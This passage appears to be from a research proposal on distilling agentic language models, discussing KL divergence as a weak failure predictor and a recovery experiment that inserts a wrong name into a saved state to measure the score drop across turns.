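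KL would be a poor outcome measure, since Zhou and colleagues found that at late turns it is a weak predictor of which runs will fail. Experiments should also record errors by both turn number and total task length. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for a small distilled model and finds that changing only an inactive task-length field affects the model much less than a long history does.

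*Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) restores a saved state and has the same frozen student continue from it twice, once with a hint from the teacher and once without. The experiment could measure recovery in a similar way, by having the student continue once from a correct file and once from the same file with a wrong name inserted. The difference in points would show how much a single mistake lowers the score of a student trained with each divergence. Repeating the test at different turns would show whether the drop grows with the number of turns left.
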